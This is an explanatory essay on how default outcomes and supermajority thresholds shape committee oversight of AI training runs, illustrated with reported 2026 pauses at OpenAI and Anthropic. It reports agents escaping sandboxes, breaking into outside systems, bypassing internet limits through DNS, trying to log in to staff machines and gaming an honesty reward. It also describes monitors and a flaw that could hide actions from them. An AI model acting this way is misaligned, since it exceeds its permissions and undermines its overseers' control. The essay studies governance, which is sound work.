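# Reversion points and moving status quos when AI training is already underway

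## What is a reversion point, and how does it change what a vote threshold does?

A reversion point, or default, is the outcome that takes effect when a vote fails or nobody makes a decision. Most bodies that vote have one, whether or not anybody chose it. If a town turns down its school budget, for example, the schools will still spend some amount next year, and state law may fix that amount. The idea comes from political economy, the study of how groups make decisions about money and policy, where economists developed it for local referendums on spending. It matters for artificial intelligence because a training run, the computation that builds a large AI model, can last for weeks or months, and the people with authority over it may have to vote on it while it is going.

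Suppose a committee of nine oversees an AI training run and needs six votes to change anything. People usually write such rules out of caution, to keep a narrow majority from pushing through something drastic. But if a test result during the run worries the members and five of them want to halt, they are one vote short, and the run continues against the majority's wishes.

This result depends on what the committee needs six votes for, as well as on the number itself. The status quo is the policy or activity in force at the time of a vote, which here is a training run in progress. The reversion point is what happens if a proposal fails. People often call this the status quo too, because things usually stay as they were when a proposal fails. But if permission to train expires on a fixed date, the status quo is a run in progress and the reversion point is a halted run. A supermajority is a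 required share of the votes above one half, such as two thirds. A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal stops a proposal from passing. When passing takes six of nine votes, that is four members, since only five remain to vote for it.

The committee can hold either a stop vote or a renewal vote. Under a stop vote, the run continues unless enough members vote to halt it. Under a renewal vote, the run halts unless enough members vote to continue it. If the threshold is six either way, four members can block a halt under a stop vote or further training under a renewal vote.

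### Counting to six

Let *s* be the number of members who want to halt, and assume for now that all nine vote and vote for what they want.

| Want to halt (*s*) | Want to continue | Stop vote (six votes to halt) | Renewal vote (six votes to continue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 9 to 6 | Run continues | Run continues |
| 4 | 5 | Run continues | Run halts |
| 5 | 4 | Run continues | Run halts |
| 6 to 9 | 3 to 0 | Run halts | Run halts |

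When the committee leans heavily one way, the procedure makes no difference. When four or five members want to halt, the default alone decides the outcome. If five want to halt, a renewal vote gives the majority its way, which favors renewal votes for anyone who thinks the majority should prevail. But if four want to halt, a renewal vote halts training even though most of the committee wants to continue. Each procedure favors one side in close cases, and which side should be favored depends on how bad a mistaken halt is compared with a mistaken continuation.

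If a training run needs six of nine votes to be renewed, four members can halt it by declining to renew. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) collects rules that similarly let a minority change the status quo, including the Rule of Four, by which four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can put a case on the Court's agenda. Vermeule notes that the usual worry about such rules is that the majority will reverse the decision later. But if restarting the run also takes six votes, five members who regret the halt cannot reverse it on their own.

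The count generalises. Take a committee of *n* members with a threshold of *q* votes, where *q* is more than half of *n*. A stop vote halts the run when *s* is at least *q*. A renewal vote keeps the run going when the other *n* − *s* members number at least *q*, so it halts the run when *s* is at least *n* − *q* + 1, which is the size of the blocking minority. The default therefore decides whenever

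*n* − *q* + 1 ≤ *s* ≤ *q* − 1,

and that range contains 2*q* − *n* − 1 whole numbers. At six of nine this gives two, as in the table. At five of nine it gives none, so under simple majority rule with full attendance a stop vote and a renewal vote are the same thing. At seven of nine it gives four. At eight of nine it gives six, and the default settles everything from a 7–2 split in favour of continuing to a 7–2 split in favour of halting. (With an even number of members a simple majority leaves one case over, the tie.)

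When a committee raises its vote threshold for safety, more of the possible vote splits end in the default, which helps only if the default is the safer outcome.

The zero at five of nine reflects Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that simple majority rule is the only procedure that meets a short list of conditions. One condition is symmetry, which means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Ordinary supermajority rules are not symmetric. They have what Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, call a "default option", which wins if no rival reaches the threshold, even if nobody votes for it. Goodin and List note that the default option is typically the status quo but could logically be any option. Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, makes the same point and imagines rules under which some specially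 protected choice would win with the support of a large enough minority, whether or not it was the status quo. He knew of no examples, and thought that supermajority devices in real democracies protect the status quo "whatever the status quo happens to be". A rule that requires six of nine votes to renew training fits his description, because four votes are enough to halt training that is already underway.

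A committee overseeing a training run cannot avoid having a default. Goodin and List describe a symmetrical rule that requires the same supermajority for every option and chooses nothing if none reaches it. That is tolerable for some questions, and they suggest ways to fill the gap, such as leaving the matter to the member states of a federation. In a training run, though, the machines will either train or not over the next hour, so if neither course gets six votes, one of them will happen anyway.

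### Members who do not vote

The table also assumed full attendance. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, points out that a threshold is incomplete unless it specifies whether it is a share of the members who vote or of all members. A fixed requirement of six votes out of nine is a share of all members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

Because the committee's threshold counts all nine members, absence always helps the default. If five members vote to halt, one votes to continue and three are travelling, a stop vote that needs six of nine fails and the run continues. A rule that required two thirds of the votes cast would halt it. Under a renewal vote with the same six-vote threshold, five votes to continue and four absences halt the run, although nobody voted to halt it. Whether a rule counts absent members can matter more than the size of its threshold.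 In Vermeule's example, 40 of 100 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 do not vote. The measure passes if it needs two thirds of the votes cast, but fails if it needs a majority of the whole membership.

A member who wants more training but would rather not be seen voting for it can miss a stop vote, let training continue, and blame a scheduling conflict. Vermeule does not think such ambiguity is always bad, because it can protect members from interest groups that would punish an open vote. But on a committee that answers to the public, it makes it hard to tell who is responsible.

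Existing institutions settle these details in different ways. The Council of the European Union adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to its *Qualified majority* page. Abstentions count as votes against. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a law, whatever their combined population. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States alone can block amendments, which need 85% of weighted votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note.

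### Where the term comes from

In the 1970s, the standard economic account of public spending held that majority voting delivers roughly what the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, wants, because competition for votes pulls candidates' offers toward the middle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, objected that many spending votes involve no such competition. A school superintendent or a highway department draws up a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. The outcome then depends partly on what they get if they reject it. Romer and Rosenthal used the terms "fall-back position" and "reversion rule"; "reversion point" appears in a section title of their follow-up article, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

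Suppose the median voter wants spending of 50 on a scale that starts at zero, and dislikes departures equally in either direction, so 20 is as bad as 80. The proposer wants as much spending as possible. If rejecting a proposal leaves spending at 20, the proposer asks for 80, and the median voter, who is indifferent, votes yes by the model's convention for ties. If rejection leaves spending at 40, the most she will accept is 60. With a reversion point *r* below 50, the proposer gets 100 − *r*, so a reversion point of zero yields 100, twice what the median voter wants. With a reversion point of 50 or above, no increase can pass and spending stays at *r*.

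The arithmetic assumes that the only issue is how much to spend, that each voter's preferences are symmetric around her ideal, and that the proposer knows those preferences and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. There is no second vote, which leaves out the case where each decision sets the fall-back for the next. Romer and Rosenthal did not assume symmetry. They required only that each voter have a single ideal level of spending and like other levels less the further they are from it, and they proved that, for fall-backs below the median ideal, a lower fall-back never leads to lower approved spending. A voter who prefers 70 to a fall-back of 40 has her ideal somewhere above 40, so she likes 20 even less than 40 and will also take 70 over 20. Lowering the fall-back therefore never loses the proposer a vote. The median voter's special role does depend on symmetry. In a three-voter example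 in the paper, the person whose vote the proposer needs changes several times as the fall-back improves.

All of this happens under simple majority rule, where the nine-member count showed that the default decides nothing. The reversion point still matters because it determines how bad a "no" would be, and so how much people will accept to avoid it. A supermajority rule changes how much the proposer can get. Suppose nine members have ideals of 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the reversion point is 20. A proposer who needs five votes gets 80. A proposer who needs six gets 60, because the member whose ideal is 40 now holds the deciding vote. The higher threshold restrains the proposer here, but if the reversion point is zero, 80 passes again with six votes.

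Requiring a renewal vote is not necessarily the safe choice. If failure to renew means no training at all, and the company running the project writes the proposals, it can ask for a bigger run than most members want and count on them to prefer it to nothing. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about "sunset" laws, under which government programmes lapse unless Congress reauthorises them. They suggested that where a majority would not accept a programme ending, the threat of its ending may strengthen the agency that runs it. This was speculation beyond their formal model, and it depends on the agency keeping control of the agenda. A committee whose members can amend the proposal, or put forward a smaller one, is in a much better position.

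Oregon later provided something close to a test of the model. The state let each school district levy a certain amount without asking its voters. The formula started from the district's 1916 finances and added 6% a year, and for many districts the result was zero. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon replaced this with a "safety net", under which the fall-back was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the change sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Two of the three had built the original theory, and school levies are very different from AI training, but the result is in the direction the model predicts.

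### Legal default and actual default

A statute determined Oregon's fall-back figure. In another example from the 1978 paper, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. If the voters refuse the money, the fall-back is the old bridge. How much they will pay for the new bridge depends on how good the old one is, which no law determines.

The legal default is the outcome that the rules prescribe when a vote fails, and the actual default is what then happens. The distinction usually doesn't matter, but it does in a training run, because a computation that has started needs no fresh permission to continue. Suppose the committee holds a renewal vote in which five members want to halt and only four vote to renew. Under the charter, the run is over. If the engineers who operate the computers shut it down on the expiry date without further instruction, the result is the one in the table. But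 if they wait for an order, and issuing one takes six committee votes, the five cannot issue it. The run then continues after its permission has lapsed, so in practice the committee has to vote to stop the run, even though the charter requires a vote to renew it.

The mismatch can go the other way. A charter may let a run continue by default, but if the budget or the contract for computing time expires, a deadlocked committee gets a halt that its rules don't provide for. The actual default can also become better or worse after the vote. Filling in the table for a real committee would require reading its charter and finding out who can switch off the machines and who can give the order.

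## What carries on if nobody decides while a model is being trained?

Whoever fills in that table would also have to find out what is running on the machines. A company that builds large AI models has many computations going at once, and a vote to halt "the run" may stop one of them and leave the rest running.

### How a run proceeds

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with pre-training. The developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text, and the computation adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until it predicts text well. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks in "environments", each made up of a task and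 a way of scoring the result, and the computation adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Many environments let the model run code or use tools. So unlike in pre-training, the model takes actions during RL, and some of those actions can reach computers outside the training system.

During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which training can resume. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used one to discard three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a checkpoint from before it had learned these behaviors,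 changed the training environments and resumed training.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares companies' safety policies. Under these policies, companies typically evaluate models during training as well as before and after release, and halt development if their safeguards are insufficient. Evaluators can test a saved copy of the model while training continues, so their results describe an earlier version, and three days was long enough for Mythos Preview to pick up habits that Anthropic wanted gone. Training continues while a committee waits for test results, unless its rules suspend the run in the meantime.

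Meanwhile, the company's own staff may already be using the unfinished model, or another unreleased one. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had withdrawn internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, after limited use revealed kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. It had since restored access with new monitoring, which it tested by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be of low severity. One was a failed, unjustified attempt to log in to other employees' machines.

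### What halting involves

Halting a training job is simple in outline. Engineers stop the computation, keep the latest checkpoint and free the chips. They can later resume from that checkpoint, losing only the work done since it was saved and the time spent paused. But idle chips still cost money, so a company has good reason to give them other work, and restarting the halted run then means taking them back from whoever is using them.

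Rolling a model back to an earlier checkpoint undoes what it has learned since then, but it doesn't reverse the model's actions, such as taking down information it has posted online. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that last summer OpenAI agents found publicly available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

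How quickly anyone can stop a job depends on the technical system that controls it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system OpenAI now has. Each research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns any output. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because stored permissions remain valid until they expire. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the system blocks every request until it recovers.

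That last feature is a reversion point built into software, because the models stop when the control fails. It already applied to research on frontier models (the most advanced ones) when The Insider reported on it in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. Control Room works by withholding a model's outputs, so it should be able to stop RL, evaluations and internal use, which all need outputs. It is less clear that it would stop pre-training, which doesn't need them.

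### Four things that "no decision" can leave in place

Suppose the nine-member committee meets while a run is going and cannot agree on anything. Depending on how the company has arranged its work, at least four different things might follow:

- The job halts, and the engineers keep its weights.
- The run goes on until it has used the amount of computing that the committee approved for it.
- The whole programme goes on, including the next run and the preparations for it.
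- Unfinished models stay in internal use, whatever happens to training.

A charter could set different defaults for the current run, the use of existing checkpoints, and preparation for later runs. If six members vote to halt the run, staff can still use last week's checkpoint, and another team can keep preparing a larger run for the spring. Stopping either activity takes a separate motion with six votes. Members who lose the vote on the run may still have the four votes they need to block those motions.

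It is also debatable whether a run is still the same run after engineers go back to a checkpoint, change the environments and resume, as Anthropic did in February. A committee that approved a fixed amount of computing would have to decide whether the three discarded days of training count towards it. If they don't, every rollback raises the total actually used.

A limit on one stage of training can leave later stages unrestricted. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree not to pass a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. He suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one measure of capability. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), training after pre-training can make a model more capable without changing its pre-training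 perplexity. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and keep improving, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

### OpenAI's August pause

The pauses of 2026 show what companies halt and what they leave running, but not how committee members would vote. Company management decided on the pauses, and the companies have reported no committee vote on them.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff had determined that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.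 In the meantime, the evaluation kept running because it didn't need anyone's approval to continue.

After the attack, OpenAI reversed this default for part of its work. It paused its frontier models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately and decided whether it could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Under that procedure, a workload that nobody reviews stays paused.

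The same announcement disclosed a widely reported two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

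Smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that both companies were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping".

To resume, OpenAI required stronger isolation of workloads from one another and from the internet, as well as monitoring of all RL and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce output. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is a false alarm. Under this rule, an unresolved disagreement among the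 people on duty leads to a pause, whereas in July the agents had carried on.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run for longer than two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the company restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused" on 28 August, once it had put the new requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. But the August announcement had called the large run "planned" and "on hold", which suggests it had not begun. The difference could matter a good deal to a committee. If the run had not started, the default was no run, and somebody had to approve it. But if OpenAI had started the run and then paused it, the company had already approved it once, and a member could argue that resuming it needed no new decision.

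### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in an RL run was looking for information about the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it found that the training environment's domain-name system, which translates web addresses, could still reach the public internet, and it used this to send questions to an outside chatbot. It first sent a test question about the capital of France and, after getting the right answer, sent 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report.

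OpenAI's monitor caught this, but the run did not stop automatically, although it was expected to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI had tightened its rules a month before, and its written policy was to pause when in doubt. The actual default differed from the legal one, because the run continued while staff worked out what was supposed to happen.

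OpenAI then extended the halt beyond that run, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference here means running a model to get output from it, so the pause covered internal use as well as training and was much broader than August's. The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped. If it applies to the whole list, pre-training, which involves no tools, could have continued. News reports mostly described a pause in training. On 23 October, some weeks after the pause had ended, OpenAI announced that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", which fits either reading.

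OpenAI made resuming training conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on further testing in which its own agents tried to escape their sandboxes (the sealed environments in which they run). The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

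The length of this pause depends on which halt one counts. OpenAI's figure of eleven days starts on 20 September, when it stopped the affected run. Condon dates the wider halt to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed a separate set of incidents on government websites, so that halt would have lasted about six days.

OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised what the agent did. This is the most final decision in any of these pauses, but it applies to only one model, and OpenAI remains free to train another by the same method. It had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. That did not stop it from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

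Outsiders have had little part in judging whether the company met its own conditions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear.

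After October the strictest containment applies to training, and OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet. But once a model moves into internal deployment, employees can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of a policy document that OpenAI published on 18 November. At that stage OpenAI relies more on live monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. Astra also had to pass an evaluation before OpenAI would widen its internal use. After that, the model stays in use until someone withdraws it. A halt on training would therefore leave models running in the setting where they have the most access.

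### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic also had incidents in July. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, internal ones. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

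A single RL run draws on many environments, and a company can remove some of them while the run continues on the rest. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, described Anthropic's decision as a pause in the training of unreleased models. Anthropic's account doesn't say whether any whole run stopped, so the two descriptions could both be fair, but a committee's idea of what had halted would depend on which one it read.

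To restart the environments, Anthropic built a classifier that automatically flags attempts to probe or escape them. The version for evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the task has already stopped when a person judges what happened. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

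Anthropic had tried something similar in April, when it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. Training can continue during such a freeze, so its effect depends on whether the existing environments stay in use. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of them during the freeze and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before entering another training run, which works like a renewal vote for individual environments. Elsewhere the default was still to continue. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

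At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing pre-training of its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. Neither company had delayed the start of a large model in the summer. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and the company was moving more than 100 other staff. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

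Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. If pre-training begins in January unless somebody extends the delay, a disagreement among Anthropic's leaders would let the run go ahead. If it begins only after somebody confirms that the safeguards are good enough, a disagreement would prolong the delay. The announcement is consistent with both procedures, which would lead to different outcomes only if the leaders disagreed.

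### Requiring a safety argument first

Requiring a written argument for continuing a training run would put the burden on those who want to continue. Engineers in industries where failures kill people have long used "safety cases", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's September 2026 statement "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" would extend the idea from deployment to training, so that a frontier run would continue only if someone could produce such an argument.

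The September incident shows how a safety case can fail. OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The monitor did raise an alert, as assumed, but the agent still had hours before anyone stopped the run. A safety case that covers detection but not how quickly someone will act on it is incomplete, because the run continues by default until someone stops it.

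OpenAI has since built part of the requirement into its systems. The Insider reports that every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification, and that Control Room gives no output to jobs that someone has stopped. A new job should therefore not start if its safety argument is incomplete. If an assumption in the safety case for a run already going turns out to be false, the September precedent is that OpenAI stops the run and pauses similar work until it has fixed the problem.

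An argument that is merely weak or unfinished is harder to deal with, because no single event exposes it. Engineers may still be gathering evidence, or two reviewers may disagree about whether there is enough. In the meantime, the run continues if approval lasts until somebody revokes it, and the safety case then works as a stop vote after the first approval. For the safety case to work as a renewal vote, approval would have to lapse at set points, such as after a certain amount of computing, and the run would have to halt if the team had not updated its argument by then.

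The requirement also does not bind OpenAI the way a statute would. A company can drop its own policy unless a law or contract gives someone else the power to enforce it. The companies in METR's comparison reserve the right to revise their policies as they learn more. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop development that poses an unacceptable safety risk, but it decides what is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its compliance with legal requirements for frontier models, applies to models it has deployed externally and to some internal deployments where a model might get around human oversight. A model still in training that nobody inside the company is using yet appears to fall outside it.

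## What does a supermajority protect when the status quo grows riskier?

The counts so far treated a vote as a single event, but a run that a committee approved in March may be much more dangerous by June. The model has learned more, staff may have given it more tools, and a test may have produced an unexpected result. A high threshold for stopping protects the permission granted in March, even if the run it allows has become much riskier.

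### Consent as protection

The best-known case for high thresholds comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two American economists who were worried about governments. They asked which voting rule a rational person would choose for her community if she did not know which side of future votes she would be on. They thought she would weigh two kinds of cost.

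A voter's external costs are the costs that other people's decisions impose on her. Suppose any resident of her town can order repairs to his own street at taxpayers' expense. Residents will order too many, and she will help pay for them. There will be fewer orders if two residents must agree, and fewer still if ten must. If everybody must agree, she will veto anything that leaves her worse off. Let *C*(*k*) be the external costs she expects when *k* of the *n* residents must agree. *C* falls as *k* rises, and reaches zero when *k* = *n*.

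Decision costs, *D*(*k*), are the time and trouble of getting agreement, and they rise with *k*. Under a low threshold, if one person asks too much for his vote, the others can turn to somebody else. Costs rise steeply near unanimity because when every vote is necessary, each person can hold out for the whole gain. The rational resident chooses the *k* that minimizes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock expected people to accept lower thresholds for most government services, and something close to unanimity for decisions that could do them severe damage, such as changes to their property rights. Training a powerful model could also do severe damage, but a high threshold protects people from that damage only if it applies to starting and continuing a run, not just to halting one.

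Buchanan and Tullock wrote that a person can be sure others will never impose costs on her only if unanimity applies to "all decisions, public and private". If a company needed everyone's agreement before it could train a model, anyone could block a dangerous run. But if the unanimity rule applies only to the committee's decisions to interfere with the company, anyone on the committee who likes the run as it is can block the interference.

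### The smoking chimney

Buchanan and Tullock knew that private activity harms people, and their answer was bargaining. In the book's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. Leaving aside the cost of organising, they argue that if the smoke does real harm, the residents can pay a tax that compensates the owners for installing equipment to clean it, and everybody will vote for the scheme. If no such scheme can win everyone's assent even without organising costs, they conclude that the harm is "only apparent and not real".

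A numerical example shows what is wrong with that conclusion. Suppose the smoke does 100 of damage a year and the equipment costs 150 a year. The residents will pay at most 100 and the owners will accept no less than 150, so they make no deal and the residents keep losing 100 a year. Perhaps the equipment would be a waste of money, but the harm is real. Now suppose the factory needs the residents' consent to make smoke. It will offer them between 100 and 150, which is less than the equipment costs, and they will accept. The factory makes smoke under either default, but the residents are compensated only if it needs their consent.

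The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, quoted the chimney passage in full and called it analytically incorrect. He referred readers to the philosopher Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) for this and his later criticisms of Buchanan and Tullock. The objection is that people can harm one another while government policy stays the same, so a rule that makes policy hard to change protects people from new laws but leaves them exposed to everything existing laws allow. In Rae's example, such a rule can protect a person's right to keep a twenty-seventh fur coat when somebody else's sick child needs food.

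Barry also worried about what he called the "offensive veto", where a group threatens to block a useful measure unless it gets something in return. If a committee needs all nine members' votes to halt a run, the last member to agree could demand a major concession, such as a promise that the next run will be larger.

Rae argues that universal consent is impossible because a group cannot avoid having a default. He quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom: "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". If one member of the committee wants the run to continue and another wants it to halt, one of them will get an outcome she voted against. No voting threshold can prevent this, and a unanimity rule only determines which member it will be.

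Rae argues that unanimity looks best to someone who thinks an unwanted decision would hurt her far more than the lack of a decision she needs. If the two would hurt her equally, majority rule serves her better, as he had shown in 1969. Assuming that the unwanted decision would hurt far more may be reasonable for a town considering a new tax. This becomes less reasonable for a training run as the danger rises, because the harm from failing to halt grows every month, while an unnecessary halt does about as much harm as before.

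Alexander Hamilton made this point long before this debate, in a passage from *Federalist* 22 that Rae cites. Arguing against requiring more than a majority, Hamilton imagined a country that needs peace while its wartime ally wants the war to continue. The ally could block peace by bribery much more easily if peace required two thirds of the votes than if it required a simple majority. Rae called the example "almost clairvoyant". A war, like a training run already underway, continues unless someone acts to stop it.

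Tullock replied in the same year with *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975). He wrote that markets are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help one person without hurting another, when no costs fall on outsiders. Markets come close when those costs are trivial, which he thought was the usual case. He may well be right about purchases like bread, but his argument is little reassurance about training runs, since nobody would set up a committee to oversee one if the costs to outsiders were trivial.

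Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, offer a better defence. They take seriously the charge that supermajority rules privilege the status quo, but argue that anyone who rejects its special position needs some other "measuring stick" for deciding which arrangements are legitimate. Buchanan doubted that there was one apart from people's actual agreement, and he did not want economists to impose their own values in its place. On this view, he started from the status quo because any negotiation has to start there. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) similarly says that Buchanan gave the status quo no moral weight.

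This is a good answer to someone who wants to replace existing arrangements with his own idea of justice. It is weaker when the risk of a run has tripled since the committee approved it. The members agreed to a run at the earlier risk, so their own agreement provides a standard for judging the run now.

Buchanan's approach doesn't require stop votes either. He and Tullock thought that people could unanimously agree in advance to make later decisions by smaller majorities. Nine members who do not yet know which side they will be on could equally agree in advance that training will end unless they renew it. But the approach can't supply the consent of people outside the committee. Munger and Vanberg note that Buchanan's picture of politics as exchange includes the whole community, which leaves no third parties. Here, most of the people a training accident might hurt would have no seat on the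 committee.

### Wicksell's zero

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell preceded Buchanan and Tullock with his 1896 essay "A New Principle of Just Taxation". He wanted everyone to benefit from public spending by at least as much as they paid in tax. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains that he argued a unanimous vote would guarantee this, since anyone who expected to get less than she paid could block the spending.

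On Rae's reading, however, Wicksell's scheme requires unanimity "to increase or sustain spending". The reversion point is therefore zero, and a programme that everyone supported last year ends if one person stops supporting it. If any change in policy required unanimity instead, that person could keep a programme going against everyone else's wishes.

A zero default usually strengthens whoever writes the proposals, as it did for Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendents, but requiring unanimity reduces that advantage. In the earlier example, a proposer who needed six votes out of nine could get 80 if the alternative was nothing. If she needs all nine, the most she can get is 20, because the voter who wants 10 would prefer nothing to any larger amount.

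Wicksell's scheme is much closer to a renewal vote than the other one is. Training uses computing time that somebody has to pay for every hour, so a rule that cuts off the money also stops the run. Rae points out that the scheme is undefined where spending is not the issue. This happens in AI once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people can run the model on their own machines even if the developer's budget is cut.

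Rae also objected that the argument for unanimity requires each person's agreement. Wicksell imagined a parliament elected by proportional representation giving that agreement, and Rae thought even minor departures like this made the logic collapse. A committee of nine is a much bigger departure, so even its unanimous vote to continue training isn't the consent of everyone at risk.

### Policies that change without a vote

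A law can stay the same while its effects change. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson call this drift, and one of their examples is a minimum wage set in dollars. If prices rise by 3% a year, the wage loses about a quarter of its value in ten years unless lawmakers raise it. Employers gain what workers lose, so the two sides' representatives cannot agree on a new law, and the wage keeps losing value. A supermajority requirement makes this more likely, because the side that gains from drift needs fewer votes to block a correction.

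The effect of permission to train can drift in the same way. Suppose a committee allows a company a fixed amount of computing. If the company finds more efficient training methods, the same computing will produce a more capable model than the committee had in mind. Or suppose the committee allows employees to use an unfinished model, and over the following months they connect it to more of the company's systems. The permission is unchanged in both cases, and some committee members may be happy with the result.

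Other changes are bad for everybody. Callander and Martin (2017), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, call these changes decay, and their main example is the arrival of the car. Cities had traffic rules written before cars, and thousands of children died. Everyone agreed that the rules had to change, but they disagreed about how, and the new rules favoured drivers over pedestrians.

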